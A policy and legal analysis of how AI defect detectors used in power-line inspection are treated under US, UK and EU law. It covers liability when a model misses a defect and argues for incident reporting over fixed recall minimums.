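Federal guidance on AI is voluntary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries, advises operators to test AI before relying on it, keep people responsible for safety decisions and plan for failures. This advice is useful for a filter, although a program that examines drone photographs in an office may not count as operational technology, which means the computers that monitor or control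 physical equipment. The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology covers any AI system but leaves each organization to choose its own measures and limits.

Other states are adopting wildfire plans like California's. Texas has a rule requiring them, according to the American Public Power Association. Idaho regulators review investor-owned utilities' plans every year under the Wildfire Standard of Care Act, according to T&D World's *Idaho Commission Approves New Wildfire Mitigation Plan Process for Utilities* (2025). As its name suggests, the act also connects the plan to how a court judges the utility's care after a fire, so the details of an inspection program can matter as much in a lawsuit as in the regulator's review.

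### Britain's duty to inspect and Ofgem's AI guidance

British law has a broader inspection duty than California's. The Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 require network companies, so far as is reasonably practicable, to inspect often enough to know what action they need to take. Companies must also keep inspection records for substations and overhead lines for at least ten years. Because the duty concerns what the company knows, a company whose model misses many defects could be in breach even if it flew every inspection on schedule. But "reasonably practicable" lets companies weigh the risk against the cost, and the regulations set no maximum miss rate.

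Ofgem's 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector covers governance, risk assessment and staff skills. Ofgem asks companies to match their precautions to the risk of each use. The guidance creates no new legal obligations, and companies remain bound by their licenses and existing safety law. A network company could use the guidance to justify light checks on a model used as a second reader and much stricter checks on one used as a filter, but it would have to choose the acceptable miss rate itself.

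After the official review of the North Hyde fire in 2025, Ofgem opened an investigation into whether National Grid had met its existing legal and license obligations. It could do the same, without an AI-specific rule, if a company relied on an untested model for maintenance.

### Whether a defect detector is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI intended for use as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers property or people's health and safety. It is debatable whether a detector of broken insulators meets this definition.

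The case for including it starts with the second half of the definition. If a filter misses a broken insulator, nobody looks at the photograph and the insulator may drop a live wire. The Act's introductory text gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example of safety components in critical infrastructure. Such a monitor can protect a pipe by warning of trouble, without controlling a valve, and a defect detector does much the same for a power line. The text also says that infrastructure can function without its safety components. This fits a defect detector too, since electricity keeps flowing if the detector is switched off.

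The case against relies on the word "directly" in the introductory text, which describes systems that directly protect infrastructure or people and whose failure might directly lead to danger. A defect detector only produces information. A reviewer has to confirm the flag, an engineer has to plan the repair and a crew has to carry it out. Any crack the detector misses was also there before it examined the photograph. The photograph may be months old when a wire breaks, whereas a pressure monitor detects a danger that may be minutes away.

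This argument works better for a second reader than for a filter, because it is hard to claim that a program protects nothing when the utility has replaced people with it.

The Act also has exemptions for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. One covers AI that improves the result of work a person has already completed, which closely matches a second reader. Another covers preparatory tasks, which could include sorting photographs if inspectors eventually open them all. A filter fits neither exemption well, because no inspector reviews the photographs it clears. A vendor that relies on an exemption has to document its reasons.

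| Use of the detector | Probable status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listing equipment for an inventory | Not high-risk | It does not decide whether equipment is safe |
| Second reader | Not high-risk, or exempt | An inspector has already judged the structure |
| Sorting, with every photograph opened | Probably exempt | It prepares work for an inspector |
| Filtering | Probably high-risk | Nobody checks the photographs it clears |

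These classifications are an interpretation, and no court has ruled on them. They also depend on how the utility uses the model in practice. If inspectors never reach the bottom of a sorted queue, the argument for the preparatory-work exemption becomes much weaker.

The provider of a high-risk detector, usually the vendor, would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training and test data, keep technical documents, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The provider would also have to log events and monitor performance after the sale. A utility that develops a detector for its own use is also a provider. A utility that buys one has fewer duties, which include following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, and keeping its logs for at least six months.

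The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but it sets no minimum recall for a defect detector. A provider could therefore declare a recall of 80 percent, and any dispute would be over whether that was appropriate for a filter. For this category, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body.

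Providers also have to report serious incidents, even if the link to the AI system is indirect. These include deaths, serious damage to property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for such a disruption of critical infrastructure. If a wire failed and started a fatal fire, the provider would quickly need the old photographs and the model's scores to judge whether a missed defect had contributed. The provider would not have to report misses that caused no serious harm.

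These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted that year, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the category that includes electricity supply. A detector already in service by then will come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A utility that installs a filter in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to the same filter installed a month later.

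### Who pays when a contractor's model misses a defect

Suppose a California utility hires a company to photograph its lines and run a detector on the pictures. The detector misses a frayed conductor, which later breaks and starts a fire that burns down a neighborhood. The homeowners would almost certainly sue the utility, and they might not need to prove that anyone was careless.

Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, California property owners can claim compensation when public infrastructure damages their property. In *Barham v. Southern California Edison* (1999), a state appeals court applied the doctrine to a privately owned electric company. Owners must show that the damage resulted from a risk inherent in how the utility designed, built or maintained its system, as the California Supreme Court explained in a 2019 sewer case, but they do not have to show negligence. A utility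 that had tested its detector thoroughly could still owe compensation for damage from a defect it missed.

Claims for deaths and injuries usually do require proof of negligence, and the utility may try to blame the contractor. California courts have long limited that defense. In *Snyder v. Southern California Edison* (1955), the state's supreme court held that the company could not pass its duties under the commission's rules for power lines to a contractor. Later rulings restricted such claims by contractors' own employees, but a member of the public hurt by a fallen wire could still rely on the principle. It should still apply with full force when the utility buys a model from a contractor.

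The closest precedent for dividing the cost comes from Australia. The class action over the Kilmore East fire named both the network company and the contractor that had inspected the line. The case ended in 2014 with a settlement of A$494.7 million:

| Party | Payment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SPI Electricity, the network company | A$378.6 million | 76.5% |
| State agencies | A$103.6 million | 20.9% |
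| Inspection contractor | A$12.5 million | 2.5% |

A settlement is negotiated and does not establish fault, and the inspector in that case was a person. Still, the contractor whose employee had checked the pole paid only one-fortieth of the total. A software vendor less directly involved in the inspection might pay less.

The utility can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but the contract may cap the amount. If the cap equaled an annual fee of $2 million, the vendor would cover about 0.2 percent of the $829 million average loss in SDG&E's fire simulations. The vendor could also argue that the photograph was blurred, that the utility had raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, or that a reviewer had cancelled the flag. Without stored images, settings and scores, neither side could do much to prove or disprove these claims.

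Those records can also hurt the utility. If the detector had given the frayed conductor a score of 0.35, below the threshold of 0.5, the homeowners' lawyers would present the score as a warning that the company ignored, even if thousands of sound conductors scored just as high. This gives a utility a reason to delete low scores, although engineers need them to learn from misses. A rule requiring utilities to keep scores would remove the temptation.

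European law will give injured people a more direct claim against vendors. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, once member countries adopt it into national law. A person whose home burned could seek compensation from the maker of a defective detector without proving negligence, but would still have to prove that the detector was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court may presume one or both if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult. A detector that misses one conductor in a hundred is not necessarily defective, so the detection rate the vendor advertised could be important evidence.

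Regulators can penalize a utility on top of what it pays victims. PG&E faces a proposed $22 million penalty over the 2022 Mosquito Fire, which burned more than 75,000 acres. Lutz (2026) reports in *PG&E faces $22M penalty for Mosquito Fire under proposed agreement* that investigators found violations of state rules on the design, construction and maintenance of overhead lines. A utility can also face criminal charges. PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire.

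A California utility can ask the CPUC to let it recover wildfire costs from its customers instead of leaving them to its shareholders. If the utility has a safety certification, it is presumed to have acted reasonably, according to Energy Safety (2025). The certification does not protect it from liability, and opponents can challenge the presumption. They would have a good argument if the utility had let an untested filter replace its inspectors. The utility would be in a much better position if it could produce a careful comparison of the filter with human inspection, even if the filter had missed the defect that started the fire.

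A utility can also face liability for not using a model. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, which would have received weather warnings. Most other tug owners did not provide radios either, but the court ruled that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available safety device. Fire victims could make the same argument about a cheap, proven second reader. The argument would be much weaker for a filter, which removes a safeguard as well as adding one.

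### Whether models need rules of their own

Many utilities and vendors would prefer to leave things as they are. The utility already has to keep its lines safe, whatever tools it uses, and faces enormous losses if it fails, so it has good reason to test a filter without being told to. Raines (2025) writes in *Wildfire Workbook*, a guide for state utility regulators, that liability risk is driving the industry's attention to wildfire, along with pressure from insurers and credit-rating agencies.

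A legal minimum for recall could also do harm. If regulators required 95 percent, a vendor might reach it by testing on obvious damage. A model used as a second reader with 60 percent recall would fail the requirement, even though it could only add to what inspectors find. And a minimum fixed in regulation might soon be too low for newer models, leaving utilities with no legal reason to do better.

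Supporters of separate rules point out that liability works slowly and unevenly. Most missed defects never start a fire, so a utility could use a poor filter for years and save money. When a large fire comes, the losses may exceed what the company can pay. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, less than three months after the Camp Fire began. Once potential losses are large enough to bankrupt a company, even larger ones give it little more reason to be careful.

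General inspection rules also don't address mistakes that many utilities share. Suppose a vendor sells ten utilities the same detector, which can't recognize one kind of cracked clamp, and each utility discovers such a miss once every five years. To each utility, the miss would look like an isolated case. If all ten reported their misses to one place, it would receive an average of two reports a year with the same cause, and the other utilities could search their old photographs before more clamps failed.

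No existing incident system described here would collect those reports. California's SB 53 requires critical safety incident reports only from developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that excludes ordinary defect detectors. The European duty will begin in December 2027 and will cover only serious harm. Utilities already report fires to their regulators, but a report that gives the cause as "conductor failure" won't show that a model had cleared the conductor six months earlier.

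The arguments for incident reports are stronger than those for a fixed recall. A report costs little, requires no agreement on an acceptable miss rate and would be useful even for second readers. It should cover serious defects that a model missed and someone later found, whether or not they caused harm, and include the model version, the threshold and the photograph. Utilities may fear that plaintiffs would use the reports against them. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar fear among pilots by offering them limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes, and a utility regulator could try the same.

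Mandatory tests are easiest to justify when a utility wants people to stop viewing photographs that its filter did not flag. The regulator could require the utility to propose and defend a maximum miss rate for each kind of urgent damage, and to show with independent evidence that the filter meets it. California could do this mostly through existing procedures, because Energy Safety already requires utilities to set inspection targets and can enforce the ones it approves.
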